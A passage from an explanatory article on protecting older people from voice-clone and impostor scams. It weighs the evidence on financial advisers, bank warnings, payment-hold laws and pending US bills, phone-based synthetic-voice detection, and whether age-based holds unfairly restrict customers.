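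Part of the drop could reflect less reporting. According to Rice Business, the business school where two of the researchers work, early action by advisers makes a report less necessary. But Carlin and colleagues also found that financial crimes against older people fell in FBI data, which is harder to explain this way.

The deterrent effect of financial advisers may well be smaller for voice-clone scams. Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases* cites an AARP study in which people known to the victim committed 72% of elder fraud. Rice Business suggests that relatives may hesitate to steal once they learn that an adviser is watching, but a stranger abroad using a cloned voice has no such reason to hesitate.

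The 72% figure is also a reason for caution, because the trusted contact may be the thief. Naming two contacts who don't share a household would reduce that risk. Even with an honest contact, the call can be awkward. American Banker's *Banks urged to 'shift left' to fight elder fraud* quotes a consultant who advises bankers to talk about how skilled scammers are instead of how vulnerable the customer is.

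### Warnings from banks

General warnings seem to do little. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Ferwerda, 2024) examined a mass message that a large Danish bank sent to clients over 40 and found no evidence of a significant effect. Fraud is rare enough that the study could have missed a small benefit. According to a research review hosted by the FTC, people tend to forget prevention messages, and even warnings during a scam often fail, partly because scammers stir up emotions that disrupt clear thinking.

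A bank teller may offer better protection. KFF Health News describes a woman who tried to withdraw a large amount of cash. The teller said the bank didn't give out that much and quietly messaged the manager, who had known the woman for years. The manager took her into an office to talk, and the scam ended. Newspapers are more likely to hear about such successes than about customers who persuaded the teller to let a withdrawal through. Benda says scammers coach victims to lie about what a payment is for.

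### Delaying the payment

A delay reduces the urgency that the scam depends on. If the money can't be sent until tomorrow, the daughter will probably be home from work before it goes. But banks generally risk a lawsuit if they stop a payment the customer has authorised, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. State "hold laws" allow banks to delay such payments.

By March 2025, about half of US states had laws letting banks hold suspicious transactions, and more than half of the bankers in those states had used them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025). These figures don't measure how much money the holds save.

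Congress is considering two further powers:

- The Financial Exploitation Prevention Act would let mutual funds delay withdrawals when they suspect exploitation. The House passed it by 414 votes to 2 in June 2026, and the Miami Herald reported that a companion bill was pending in a Senate committee.
- The STOP Payments Fraud Act would let banks hold deposited cheques and incoming wire transfers on "reasonable suspicion" of fraud. U.S. Congress' *Strengthening Transaction Oversight and Preventing Payments Fraud Act of 2026* (2026) records that a committee sent it to the full House in September.

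The STOP bill has an advantage over a hold at the victim's own bank because it acts on the account that receives the money. It could therefore work even when the victim believes the caller completely and has lied to the teller.

Neither bill is likely to have saved Del Mastro's money, because it went to Mexico in small payments rather than through a large withdrawal from a fund or an incoming wire at a US bank. Scammers can also ask for gift cards, cryptocurrency or cash handed to a courier. Holds are more promising for large transfers, which account for most of the money older people lose.

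### Could the phone give the warning?

A phone could analyse incoming speech and warn the user if it sounds synthetic. Even a good detector would have the same problem with false alarms as human listeners. Suppose it correctly identifies 94.5% of real voices and 94.5% of cloned ones, in line with the overall score of the detector in the listening game. If one call in 100 were a clone, about one warning in seven would be correct. If the detector screened every call and one in 1,000 were a clone, fewer than one warning in 50 would be correct.

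A synthetic voice doesn't prove fraud, since a clinic may use one to confirm appointments. In a scam call, a human accomplice can do most of the talking, which leaves a voice-clone detector only a few seconds of cloned sobbing to analyse. A warning could still be useful if all it did was prompt the user to call back.

Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, tested spoken warnings on scam calls with 36 blind and 36 sighted people. Only two people pressed the key the scammer asked for, and both were blind participants who had heard a warning. Since nobody complied without a warning, the experiment can't show that warnings protect anyone. The warnings were also about scams in general and didn't flag synthetic speech. A mock call in a relative's voice, like those in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, would be a harder test.

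### Proposals from the 2026 Senate hearing

Witnesses at the July 2026 hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging wanted to stop more scam calls before they reached anyone. Benda asked Congress to make phone companies verify that a caller has the right to use the number displayed, and to let regulators act against large spoofing campaigns within 24 hours. These changes would make a trusted number harder to fake, but a call from an unknown number, like the one Del Mastro answered, would still get through.

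In testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America asked for companies to check consent before letting anyone clone a voice. Arshad reports that four of six popular cloning products Consumer Reports tested only required users to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. Stronger checks would deter casual misuse, though criminals could turn to cloning software they run themselves.

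Both witnesses supported payment delays. Benda also wants legal protection for banks that delay suspicious payments in good faith, which would benefit the banks he represents. Winters says delays are compatible with making banks share the cost of scams, because banks could help repay losses that the delays don't prevent.

### Do age-based protections take away control?

Many of these rules apply only above a certain age. AARP reports that Connecticut's hold law starts at 60. The mutual fund bill covers people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Kohn Weighs In on New Elder Protection Law*. A healthy 66-year-old could have to justify a withdrawal that a 40-year-old makes freely. Because of the delay, that person could lose a house purchase or be late in helping a grandchild who really needs it. If one in five held payments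 were a scam, the bank would make four customers wait for their own money for every one it protected.

Supporters can reply that customers keep their money during a short delay but may never recover what they lose to a scam. Rice Business also reports that states with the model law saw no rise in customer complaints or regulatory action against advisers, but customers who resent a delay may move their money elsewhere instead of complaining.

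Older people seem to want banks to step in. In an AARP survey, 97% of adults aged 50 and over said it was important to require banks and payment apps to stop suspicious transactions and warn people. But someone can support that in principle and still object when the bank stops their own payment. Even a large majority can't consent for the few who disagree.

Basing holds on the payment rather than the customer's age would answer much of the objection, and the STOP bill already depends on suspicion of fraud. Arshad notes that a Gallup survey found no difference by age in how often people fell victim to scams. *Study finds older adults particularly vulnerable to scams* (ABA Banking Journal, 2023) describes a mock government-impostor scam in which some older people without cognitive impairment were also vulnerable, so limiting holds to people with dementia would miss many victims.

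A time limit on holds also matters. *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks* (Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the STOP bill sets no maximum and leaves the length of a hold to regulators. Winters wants customers to have a decision by the end of the next business day, which would usually allow enough time to reach a daughter at work.

Banks could also let customers of any age choose protections, such as a one-day delay on large payments to new recipients. Customers could set this up while calm, so that it is already in place if a scammer later frightens them into requesting a payment. The delay must be hard to cancel during a call, or the scammer will tell the victim to switch it off.
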